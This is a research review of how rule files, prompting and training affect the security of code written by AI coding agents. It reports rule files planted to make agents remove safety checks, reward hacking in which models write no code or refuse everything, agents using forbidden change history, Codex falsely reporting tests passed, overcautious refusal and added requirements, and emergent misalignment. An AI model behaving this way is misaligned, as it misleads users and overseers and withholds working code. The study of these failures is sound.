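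Rules about the importer's code have the same problem. No permission setting can verify that a path check is correct, so the team would have to write a test for it. Yan adds that the developer gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce a rule, because enforceable and unenforceable rules look the same in the file.

Most projects have no written security rules for agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), 14.8% of 2,303 agent instruction files included security instructions. If both figures held for the same projects, only about 4% of popular repositories would give agents security instructions. The 2026 paper also cites a study of Cursor rule files in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security.

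### The OpenSSF guide

OpenSSF (2025) published a guide to writing security instructions for coding assistants. Its contributors include employees of Microsoft, Google and Red Hat, according to *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* (Balter and Wheeler, 2025). The guide draws on expert opinion and published research, and OpenSSF invites readers to experiment and report back.

The OpenSSF guide includes a long sample text to copy from, which begins "Provide secure code" and covers user input, passwords, dependencies, containers, cloud services, mobile apps and several programming languages. OpenSSF advises most users to take only the parts that fit their project, because irrelevant rules make the assistant more likely to write unnecessary or even incorrect code to defend against attacks that cannot happen.

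The importer's owner could keep the sentences on checking input and restricting access by role, and drop those on containers and phones. The sample would still lack a rule against fetching internal addresses, and its advice on file operations covers access modes and temporary files but not paths that lead outside a folder. The sample names the OWASP Top 10 and ASVS, but naming standards made almost no difference in Urmi's experiment.

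OpenSSF also suggests asking the assistant to review and then improve its answer. This kind of critique and revision worked best in Bruni's comparison. OpenSSF currently advises against assigning a role such as "software security expert", citing experiments in which the role often didn't help or made results worse. Bruni's results for roles were more mixed.

### Project CodeGuard

Project CodeGuard is a ready-made set of security rules for coding agents. The network equipment company Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and donated it in February 2026 to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members also include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cisco says existing installations will keep working and its engineers will continue to contribute.

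Project CodeGuard combines two kinds of guidance, according to *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (Santos, 2026). Some rules are always active, such as the ban on writing passwords and keys into code. Skills provide more detail when the agent needs it, for instance on checking the certificates that identify a website.

Each rule is a plain text file, and CodeGuard has programs that translate it into the format of each agent. The formats differ mainly in a short header that controls when the rule loads. For a rule on archives, the header for Claude Code could be:

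```yaml
---
paths:
  - "app/**/*.py"
---
```

Cursor's header has different fields, as an example in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Vibe Coding* shows:

```yaml
---
description: Unpacking archives from outside the team
globs: ["app/**/*.py"]
alwaysApply: false
---
```

Without translation, a team that uses both agents would have to maintain two copies of every rule.

### Cisco's test of CodeGuard

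In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, Bartlett reports Cisco's own test of CodeGuard rules. Two GPT-5 agents wrote code for the same 2,717 prompts. One had no tools, while the other could call any of 22 CodeGuard rules as a tool. Each call returned OWASP-based guidance on one area, such as deserialisation. The second agent's system prompt told it to check for relevant "coding guideline tools" before writing code. Cisco left the word "security" out of that prompt so that it would not remind the agent to consider security.

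Semgrep scanned all the code, and CodeQL scanned it where possible.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Warnings without CodeGuard | Warnings with CodeGuard | Snippets without any warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 91.2% → 93.1% |
| All | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | |

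The number of warnings fell by 36%, and the drop was statistically significant for each set of prompts. Cisco wrote its templates to match its rules, which could have inflated the drop, but the largest drop came on SecurityEval, a benchmark from outside the company. The share of snippets without warnings rose much less on the two larger sets, because about nine in ten snippets already had none.

Cisco did not check whether the code worked, which is the main gap in the test. In one of Bartlett's examples, the task was to write code that decodes data from a web request, deserialises it and returns it. The agent used `pickle.loads` without CodeGuard, but switched to `json.loads` and rejected empty requests when CodeGuard was added. The second version is much safer, but it would fail if the sender's program still produced pickle data. It also returned a finished web response instead of the data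 itself, which could break whatever code called it.

Bartlett acknowledges that scanners make mistakes, that the test used only one model, and that most prompts asked for a single file. The agent looked up rules as it needed them, so the results don't show what would happen if all 22 rules loaded in every session.

### Six levels of guidance

Guo, Patir and colleagues (*PRECEPT*, 2026) first studied whether agents learn from their own security mistakes. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same fairly small open model, Qwen3.6. They chose 14 Python tasks on which all three agents had written working but insecure code, and showed the agents the security tests their code had failed. The agents fixed the code in 85.7% of cases without breaking it.

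The fix had almost no effect on later work. When the agents met another task with the same type of weakness in a new session, they wrote working code with that weakness in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the original mistake. None of the agents saved a note about the fix for later sessions. When the researchers asked for one, nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to the original task's functions or fields. The notes helped with variants of that task but had no clear effect on other tasks with the same weakness.

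Guo and colleagues then tested whether written guidance could replace the missing lesson. They added guidance at six levels of detail to the prompts for the later tasks. The examples below are for a program that caches users' data, where an attacker could fill the memory by storing too much.

| Guidance | Example | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% |
| General reminder | Follow best practices for security | 25.3% |
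| All 218 OWASP secure coding practices | "Validate data length" is one of the 218 | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP practices | "Validate data length" and two others | 23.3% |
| Principle for a class of code | When storing outside data in a shared, long-lived store, limit the number and size of entries, and keep accepting data within the limits | 16.7% |
| Guidance for the task | Store the data only while the cache has fewer than a fixed number of entries | 6.9% |
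| Description of the correct fix | Allow fewer than 10,000 entries, each with fewer than 1,000 items | 8.1% |

The small improvements from the reminder and the OWASP practices could be due to chance. At least one of the practices directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks, so missing content doesn't explain why they helped so little. The agents did hardly any better when the researchers picked out the relevant practices by hand, so length doesn't explain it either. The practices leave the reader to work out which data needs a limit. An experienced developer may see that a cache needs one, but the model often didn't.

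Guidance written for a single task worked best, but its author has to know in advance what the agent will get wrong. A principle that covers a class of code is more practical because a team can write it once and use it for many tasks.

### One OWASP practice rewritten for the importer

The same practice, "Validate data length", applies to the importer's unlimited decompression. A rule file could include it at any of three levels:

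| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| As published | Validate data length. |
| For a class of code | When code unpacks a file from outside the team, count the bytes as they come out, and stop at a fixed total size and number of files. Do not rely on the size stated in the file. Files within the limits must unpack as before. |
| For the importer | In `import_project`, stop after 500 MB or 5,000 files in total, delete the unfinished project and return error 400. A normal exported project must still import with all its folders. |

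An agent could follow the published wording by checking `len(data)`, the compressed size of the archive, but a small archive that expands to fill the disk would pass that check. The version written for a class of code rules out this mistake. It would also help if someone later asked for a backup-restore feature, which would also unpack files.

The importer version is the easiest to test, but it applies to only one function and goes out of date if someone renames that function. Someone who knows how large real projects are also has to set its limits. A team could therefore keep the general principle in its rule file and put the importer's limits in the code, next to a test.

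### How PRECEPT revises its principles

Principles for a class of code take effort to write, and the writer has to guess where the agent will go wrong. Guo and colleagues' system, PRECEPT, starts from published guidance and revises it using the agent's actual failures. A revised principle can state when it applies, the check the code needs, and the behaviour that must still work. The agent loads an index of the principles at the start and opens the documents that seem relevant.

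Each round of revision has four steps:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks, each with functional and security tests.
2. Separate copies of the same model look for the cause of each failure. A principle may be missing, unread, misapplied or too strict.
3. They draft a revision for the whole class of code, without names or details from the training tasks.
4. The agent tries the tasks again with the old and new versions. A program accepts the revision only if the results favour it and the share of working code stays close to what the agent achieves without any principles.

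For example, the published principle on redirects required validating the address but didn't specify how. An intermediate version added a check, but the check allowed `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as the address of another site. The fix was a more precise check. When a principle is too strict, the fix is to specify what the code must still accept.

On new types of task, the finished principles raised the share of secure, working code from 41.7% to 50.6% for Codex, from 36.9% to 48.5% for Claude Code and from 36.9% to 47.8% for Qwen Code. The overall share of working code did not fall. The original published principles, loaded in the same way, raised the share of secure, working code by at most 4.6 percentage points. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on past mistakes, the agents made the same kind of mistake in 11.5% of runs, down from 26.7%.

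More than half of Codex's net gain came from ten tasks involving limits on memory or storage, where its rate rose from zero to 68%. On command injection, its rate fell from 69% to 46% because much of the code, though still secure, no longer worked. The agent had followed a principle learned from another weakness and filled in templates with Python's `str.format`, which reads double braces as literal ones. The template `Hello, {{name}}!` therefore produced `Hello, {Alice}!`.

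Producing each set of principles took at least 35,600 agent runs. Agents that use the finished principles also read about twice as much text per task. Still, an agent vendor could do the training once for all its customers, because the principles also helped agents other than the one that produced them.

The gains disappeared in larger projects. On 48 SusVibes tasks, Codex's rate of producing secure, working code was 6.9% both with and without PRECEPT's principles. Guo and colleagues examined 30 tasks on which the agent had written working but insecure code. About half required project-specific knowledge, such as the permission rules of Wagtail, a system for managing websites. On ten of the tasks the agent never opened the principles, and on most of the others it did not return to them after it began editing.

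### A one-page file that broke working code

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that a rule file can also do harm. The study was preregistered, meaning that Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before running it. Four agents extended small web applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. They worked without a rule file, with a 278-word file of engineering and security rules, and with a neutral file of similar length. One rule required a path check like the importer's.

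Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the finished code. Dhuri reviewed them without knowing which file the agent had used and found that all 31 were false alarms. Even without the rules, the agents had made none of the mistakes that the checkers looked for, so the rules had none of these mistakes to prevent.

The hidden functional tests did show a difference:

| Agent | No file | Rule file | Neutral file |
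|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's score fell because two rules conflicted on these tasks. One rule was to require an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry. This key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other rule was to implement exactly what the task asked for. Codex required the key even where the task didn't mention one, such as in a function that issues access keys. The hidden tests never sent an idempotency key, so the program rejected their requests.

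This is a clear case of overcompliance, though Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible, because the file also said to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, so a user who relied on them would not have noticed the problem. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and half of Codex's twelve applications were unaffected, so we can't tell from the study how often this would happen again.

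Dhuri also tempted three of the agents to break security rules, for instance by giving them a task that they could finish only through a forbidden part of a server. Agents tried to make forbidden requests in three of 45 runs without the rule file and two of 45 with it, too few to show whether the file mattered. A filter blocked all of these attempts. An error in Dhuri's script left the filter on in every run, so the study can't show how well the file would have worked alone.

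### Why the tests disagree

Guo and colleagues chose tasks that all three agents had got wrong, so better guidance had plenty of mistakes to prevent. The agents in Dhuri's study made none of the mistakes it checked for, so the rule file could only leave security unchanged or break something.

The rules also differed in how specific they were. CodeGuard returned guidance on one area at a time, which is closer to Guo's principle for a class of code than to a list of 218 practices. The effect sizes fit this explanation. Guo's principle reduced the share of working but insecure code by 39%, the full list reduced it by 12%, and CodeGuard reduced scanner warnings by 36%. Because CodeGuard's effect was measured differently, its similarity to the 39% reduction may be a coincidence.

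General guidance may also help stronger models more than weaker ones. The one-sentence reminder had little effect on Qwen3.6 in Guo's experiment, but a similar sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's secure-and-working rate in Wu's benchmark. A stronger model may be able to turn "Validate data length" into the right check without more detail. Repeating Guo's six levels on several models of different strengths would test this.

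A loss like Codex's could also have gone unnoticed in Cisco's test, because an agent that added an unnecessary requirement to its code would not have produced more scanner warnings.

Together, these results suggest that a rule file is most useful when it covers what the model doesn't know or regularly gets wrong. Rules that repeat what the model already does still add to the cost of running it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an experiment in which rule files raised the cost of running agents by more than 20% without significantly improving their success rate.

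The most valuable entry for the importer would be the table of who may import into which team, because neither the model nor OWASP can supply it. The agent's vendor is better placed to write general principles, because it can test them on many tasks.

### Stale, conflicting and malicious files

Rule files tend to grow. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that developers mostly change rules to correct an agent's mistakes, usually by adding another prohibition, and rarely delete old rules. A rule to unpack archives with a certain function becomes misleading when the team replaces that function. If the old function is still in the code base, the agent may keep using it even after the team has found a flaw in it.

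Anthropic warns that Claude may pick one rule arbitrarily when two conflict. Such conflicts can easily arise when different people write a company's file and a project's file. In Dhuri's case, a sentence limiting the idempotency rule to payments and webhooks would probably have prevented the problem.

An attacker can also change a rule file, for example by proposing an edit to an open-source project. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. One version recommended removing the checks and another insisted on it. Three combinations of agent and model completed up to 36 tasks in C and C++ projects. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Each agent attempted each task only once per version, so the study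 can't rule out a real effect.

Noticing the attack did not reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek's reasoning described the file as "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code" and included a decision to ignore it, but the resulting code was still insecure, though it had been secure without the malicious file. Claude Code's final messages named the file about two thirds of the time, while OpenCode's mentions of it were almost all in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that developers review changes to rule files as carefully as changes to code, and run security tests on what the agent writes.

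## Training models to write secure code by default

Rule files and PRECEPT's principles don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights determine what a model writes when nobody gives it guidance. If training made the model write secure code by default, the choir director would benefit without a rule file or a reminder.

### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text and public code. Some of that code is insecure, so the model learns insecure patterns along with secure ones. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, add that a model normally can't revise what it has written. Once it has written `pickle.load`, it will most likely continue with code that fits a pickle file.

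Later training rewards code that passes functional tests, which give no credit for a path check. GRPO, a common training method, scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a model writes eight working importers and only four check the paths, all eight get the same reward, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing about path checks.

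The usual training tasks make this worse. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four collections of 2,438 to about 50,000 tasks each for training coding agents, and notes that such collections lack security requirements. Ordinary tasks also seldom lead models to make security mistakes. In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) found that only about 0.7% of a standard set of coding instructions led a model to write code with a weakness their scanner recognised.

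### From SVEN and SafeCoder to paired programs

SVEN, from 2023, was an early attempt to close the gap. As *JevVibe* (2026) explains, it learns a "continuous prompt", a series of numbers used in place of words, which steers the model towards secure code without changing the model itself. SafeCoder, from 2024, instead fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. These mix ordinary instructions with vulnerable code and its repairs, so that the model becomes more likely to write the repaired version and less likely to write the vulnerable one.

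SafeCoder's creators took their repairs from public code and found only 465 in 145 million changes. Xu and colleagues suggest that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they publish anything, so few mistakes and repairs ever appear online. ProSec therefore gets the model to make the mistakes itself:

1. A language model rewrites an ordinary coding task so that a chosen weakness is likely to occur.
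2. The model in training writes several solutions, and a scanner picks out the insecure ones.
3. The same model reads the scanner's finding and repairs the code.
4. ProSec pairs each insecure program with a repair that the scanner accepts.

Training then makes the model prefer the repair. For each pair, it minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the preferred program's tokens − average log-probability of the rejected program's tokens) − γ)

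The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred program becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. γ sets the target difference between the two, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

ProSec also includes pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the preferred program is the ordinary one and the rejected program contains the security repair. Without these pairs, a model that learned to clean text before putting it on a web page might also clean text that it only prints to a terminal. When Xu and colleagues kept a tenth of these pairs, insecure code fell to about 6%, but the model solved only 15% of ordinary problems. With seven tenths of the pairs, the figures were 26% and 45%, so choosing between the models on security alone would have favored the less useful one.

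### Reasoning over security rules

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) teaches rules explicitly by adapting deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published for teaching models its general safety policies.

In the first stage, the model receives a task with relevant rules and examples of the weakness its code might introduce. If the task is to load a YAML file, for example, the model should recall that unchecked input is dangerous and choose the library's safe loader. Automatic checks keep only the good answers. The model then learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the task and a short general reminder, without the specific rules and examples.

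The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours those with the highest rewards. Liu and colleagues first rewarded any answer without insecure code, and the model learned to earn the reward by writing no code. They then changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. For their largest model, the first stage used about 32,000 prompts and the second about 143,000. These prompts also covered ordinary programming and attempts to get help with cyberattacks.

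The reward for refusing fits poorly with a default that users can set aside. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that sends email and tells the model not to consider security measures, and the model refuses. An agent that treated security as a default would ask which protection the user wanted to drop, or write the function securely and tell the user it had done so.

### A second model as the judge

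*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, which uses another language model to judge whether code is secure. SecCoderX first trains this judge on known vulnerable and repaired code. It then trains the coding model on 24,000 tasks in five languages. Each task is likely to cause one of 24 weaknesses, and the judge checks the answer for that weakness.

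Running tests for so many tasks would be expensive, so SecCoderX compares each new program with the one the model wrote before security training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 for a correctly marked block of code. The security score is 2 if the judge finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 for a program of roughly the original length, −0.5 for one that is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for one that is much shorter or longer. The similarity score measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

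A secure repair with the original length and a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure copy of the original earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A nearly empty program that is secure but has a similarity of 0 earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3.

This blocks the trick PurpCode's model learned, but it doesn't check whether the program works. If the original importer was broken, a secure importer that resembles it still gets a high reward. The judge also makes mistakes. Averaged over four sets of test code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

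### Revising code while writing it

Stream of Revision, the system in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, lets a model correct its code while still writing it. After writing `settings = pickle.load(f)`, for example, the model can produce a special marker, repeat `pickle.load(f)` as the part to replace, and write `json.load(f)` as the replacement. A small conventional program makes the change, and the user sees only the corrected code.

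The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction on text that contains the vulnerable code, the marker and the repair, in that order. Yang, Wei and colleagues built about 1,000 such examples from real vulnerabilities in C and C++. When they trained a model on the repaired functions alone, 66.5% of its C programs were secure, compared with 73.8% when it also learned to revise.

A third of the 40 revisions that the researchers inspected had nothing to do with security, though they found no obvious harm from these. Revision made the model's output only about 7% longer. Revision can't fix a missing permission check unless the model detects that one is needed.

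### What the published gains measure

All four methods were tested on versions of CyberSecEval, a set of coding tasks from Meta, using scanners to judge security. The right-hand column shows the share of small programming problems, separate from CyberSecEval, that the same models solved.

| Method | Model | Secure code, before → after | Problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec | CodeLlama-7B | 48.0% → 74.0% | 24.9% → 29.0% |
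| PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.9% → 76.6% | 79.9% → 82.4% |
| SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% → 69.4% | 79.9% → 82.7% |
| Stream of Revision | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 75.7% | 50.8% → 54.8% |

The rows use different sets of tasks and different scanners, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. They also make security training appear to have no downside, because the problems in the last column seldom involve security.

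Security training can make a model's code less functional on security-related tasks, even when its performance on ordinary problems holds steady. When Wu, Du and colleagues reran ProSec on CodeLlama-7B, the model's first-attempt success rate on ordinary problems stayed at 26%, but its score for doing what the user asked on security-related tasks fell from 39% to 21%. Their own method kept that score nearly level on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and a measure that counts security only to the extent that the code works rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The paper's reported gain of about 10% is the relative increase.

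Liu and colleagues also tested older methods on CWEval, which runs each program and checks whether it works and is secure. SafeCoder lowered the share of programs that passed both checks from 48% to 20%, while ProSec raised it to 56% and PurpCode to 52%. These figures are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test had 25 tasks and that PurpCode gained one. The two reruns disagree about ProSec, perhaps because they used different base models. Researchers also have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

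Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving generated code on one current model, Gemma 4 31B. Only one technique clearly beat the simple alternative of generating several answers and using a scanner to help pick the best, about as many as chance would produce. The techniques targeted speed and readability as well as security, and not all of them involved training, but a new training method still has to beat that alternative to be worth the expense.

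### A reward that favours doing less

Suppose a team trains a model to write the importer with ten functional tests and five security tests, one for each weakness. The obvious reward is a weighted sum:

reward = *w* × share of functional tests passed + (1 − *w*) × share of security tests passed

One version of the importer accepts links, folders and saved settings, and checks permission and size, but is still vulnerable to the other three attacks. A reduced version avoids those attacks by rejecting links, folders and saved settings, so it fails three functional tests. A third version rejects every archive and passes only the functional test that uses a corrupt file.

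| Importer | Functional tests | Security tests | Reward, *w* = 0.6 | Reward, *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and secure | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete but vulnerable | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Reduced | 7 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Refuses every archive | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The complete and secure importer always scores highest, but the model may hardly ever write it early in training. Training then favors whichever of the other three scores highest, which is the reduced importer whenever *w* is below two thirds. An importer that refuses everything scores the same as one that works when *w* is 0.4, and higher when *w* is below 0.4.

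*SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases 0.6 of the reward on function and 0.4 on security, as measured by a scanner. In a pilot, the scanner flagged no programs, though many failed every functional test. Under this formula, a program that fails every functional test but passes the scan still earns 0.4. Kadam's review found cases where reinforcement learning ended in trivial code, and such code can pass a scanner especially easily.

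Testing code with attacks instead of a scanner can still reward programs that are secure only because they don't work. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a program loses its security reward only if one of a fixed set of attacks succeeds, so an importer that rejects all input would keep the reward.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward in steps instead of adding up scores. A solution earns 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests and 1 if it passes both the functional and security tests. If it fails both, it earns −0.5, and the penalty is larger if the agent submits no usable change. The vulnerable importer therefore earns 0.5, and the agent can earn more only by making it secure without losing a feature.

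The drawback is that successes can be rare. If no attempt in a group passes both kinds of test, security doesn't affect how the attempts are compared. About 30% of training attempts earned the full reward on new web backends, but only 15% did in existing projects.

### Training compared with prompting

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. It tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on ten unfinished programs in four languages, each program likely to cause a particular weakness. Fine-tuning worked best, reducing weaknesses by about 80% on average, and asking the model to write its own security prompt came second.

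This comparison is strongly biased towards fine-tuning because the researchers trained the model on secure completions of the same ten programs they used to test it. A model could do well by memorising the answers. Repairs also sometimes introduced new weaknesses, often in the code meant to validate input.

*SecPI* (2026) examines whether training can make security reminders unnecessary, by training a reasoning model to behave without a security prompt as it would with one. After training on a general security prompt, the model did better than an untrained model that received the prompt. Training worked much less well with prompts that named the exact weakness, although those were the most effective prompts for the untrained model. A model may learn a general security habit more easily than it learns to act on a hint that requires knowing the weakness in advance.

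SecureVibe has a version of this method that does use specific hints. The model attempts a task without hints. A copy of it then reads the attempt with a description of the likely weakness in its prompt, and training brings the model's predictions closer to the copy's:

loss = sum over all tokens of the difference between the predictions with and without the hint

The model gets a training signal from every token, so it can learn even from attempts that fail the tests. On both of the researchers' validation sets, this version produced working code less often than the one trained with rewards, because the hints sometimes made it focus on security and neglect function.

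These experiments mostly use small, open models, because outside researchers can change their weights. The results don't show how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models to write secure code.

### Insecure code that nobody requested

Training can also make a model's code less secure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that contained security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

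The change did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the request framed as educational. It therefore depended on both the vulnerable code and the relation between the request and the answer.

One plausible explanation is that models learn unrequested vulnerabilities as a kind of betrayal and generalise from it. Code for a vulnerable web shop is useful to a teacher who requests it for a lesson, but harmful to a shop owner who didn't ask for the vulnerabilities. This fits the view that a request for software includes an unstated expectation of security.

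But the experiment tested models rather than people, so it doesn't establish what users expect. The models may have responded to harm or concealment rather than to a broken requirement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one model on insecure code with an honest note about each flaw, and another on code with a harmless defect that nobody requested, such as needless slowness. If only concealed vulnerabilities caused the effect, disclosure would matter more than the unmet expectation.

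Betley and colleagues deliberately concentrated vulnerabilities in the training answers, whereas ordinary training mixes occasional mistakes with a great deal of good code. Their result therefore doesn't mean that a model that omits a path check has bad intentions, but it does give developers another reason to screen the code they use for fine-tuning.

### Weaknesses that the training left out

To write secure code by default, a model has to learn more than individual repairs such as replacing `pickle.load` with `json.load`. Researchers usually test for this with weaknesses that were absent from training. Some of these tests are small. *DeepGuard* (2026) uses twelve scenarios that cover four weaknesses.

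It is also hard to tell which weaknesses are new to a model. *SecPI* points out that CWE entries overlap, so a weakness with an unfamiliar CWE number may need a fix the model has already learned. SecureVibe's training data had no tasks on dangerous file uploads, for instance, but the hint-based version improved on them, probably because it had seen detailed hints on path traversal. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) found that, with two models, SafeCoder beat the paper's own method by 19 to 30 points on supposedly unseen weaknesses, and suggests that SafeCoder's training data may have included them.

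Subject to those limits, some evidence suggests that the training transfers to weaknesses it did not cover. On 78 SusVibes tasks with weaknesses absent from the training data, SecureVibe's hint-based version raised the rate of secure, working solutions from 7.7% to 19.2%. On 140 backend tasks with unseen weaknesses, the version with rewards raised it from 10.7% to 17.9%.

Secure coding skills also carry over between languages, though unevenly. Stream of Revision trained models only on C and C++, and the share of secure Java programs rose from 61.6% to 70.1% for one model but fell from 76.1% to 72.7% for another.

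Simply training a model to imitate secure code can make its output less secure. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of vulnerabilities in one model's code from 30 to 58. Methods that use a stronger model as a teacher are also limited by the teacher's knowledge of security, as *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) acknowledges.

### Agents in whole repositories

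Most of these methods train a model to write a function or a single file. An agent also has to find the relevant code, notice that a security decision is involved and check its work. When Wang, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks both had solved, the less secure Qwen agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirement.

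They therefore trained Qwen on four kinds of example: ordinary tasks, tasks that named the weakness, exercises in listing unstated security requirements, and exercises in writing security tests. On new web backends, this raised the share of solutions that were both secure and working from 18.5% to 32.2%. Training on a mixture of about the same size without the last two kinds raised it to only 24.1%. Adding reinforcement learning after training on all four kinds brought it to 33.9%.

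In existing projects, the gains were much smaller. On the 100 validation tasks, the rate rose from 13.3% to 15.3% for the best version, and training on secure solutions alone lowered it to 9.3%. Security training did not seem to harm general skill, since every fully trained version solved more tasks than the original model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software.

One obstacle is a shortage of good security tests for real projects. Maintainers' tests often accept only the maintainers' own fix, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that such tests rejected 16.7% of secure solutions. A model trained on them learns to copy that fix. AuraForge has a language model write tests that check for the attack's effect, and these rejected 2.8% of secure solutions while catching as many vulnerable ones as the maintainers' tests did.

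Agents can also find the answer without solving the task. In 16% of 5,174 runs on SusVibes, they found and used the original code, mostly from the project's change history, even though the prompt forbade it. Rewarding such runs teaches the agent to search for old code. AuraForge removes the history and any installed copies before training.

After training on examples from AuraForge's 679 tasks, the small model Qwen 3.5 4B produced secure, working code for 5.9% of SusVibes tasks, up from 2.1%. Most of this gain came from writing more working code. Among its working solutions, the secure share rose only from about 16% to 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, reached 25% without this training.

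Tests like these can teach an agent to keep files inside a folder, because the right result is the same for nearly every owner. They are less suited to the question of whether guests may import, because a hidden test contains one answer and an agent can earn the reward by guessing it. Under SecureVibe's rewards, an agent that stopped to ask the owner would submit no change and receive the lowest score, −1. To train agents to ask as well, developers would need tasks in which a simulated owner can answer, with a reward for asking only when the code base doesn't settle the question.

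## Scanners as a measure of security and as feedback to the agent

Many of the results on prompting and training depend on scanners. ProSec and SecureForge, for example, used scanners both to guide the model and to judge the outcome. But fewer warnings mean better security only if the warnings point to real flaws.

### How a scanner finds weaknesses

The simplest technique is a pattern rule. The scanner parses the code into a tree of statements and function calls and reports every part of the tree that matches the rule. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, works this way, as do many of Semgrep's rules. A simplified version of Semgrep's rule against pickle looks like this, where the three dots stand for any arguments:

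```yaml
rules:
  - id: avoid-pickle
    pattern: pickle.load(...)
    message: Loading a pickle can run code. Use JSON instead.
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
```

Other scanners trace data from untrusted sources to dangerous calls. CodeQL stores the code in a database, marks outside input and anything the program computes from it as untrusted, and follows the marked values from one function to the next. CodeQL removes the mark only if the value passes through a function that the rules list as a safe filter, so the importer's own `refuse_internal` check would probably not remove it.

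No scanner can avoid both false alarms and misses on every program. Suppose the importer loads the pickle file only after a long calculation. To determine whether that line ever runs, the scanner would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Scanners therefore approximate. A scanner that treats every route through the code as possible will report flaws on some routes that never run, and one that ignores doubtful routes will miss some real attacks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that CodeQL raises false alarms when it treats a risky pattern cautiously, and misses flaws that depend on exact values or on what happens while the program runs.

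Scanner rules also match code regardless of its purpose. A nightly job that loads a pickle file it wrote itself triggers the same warning as the importer, even though no outsider can modify the file.

On the original importer, typical rules would probably give these results:

| Weakness | Pattern rules | Data tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | Reported | Missed, because the trail ends when the program saves the file to disk |
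| Server-side request forgery | Depends on the library (a rule for Python's `urllib` doesn't match `requests.get`) | Reported |
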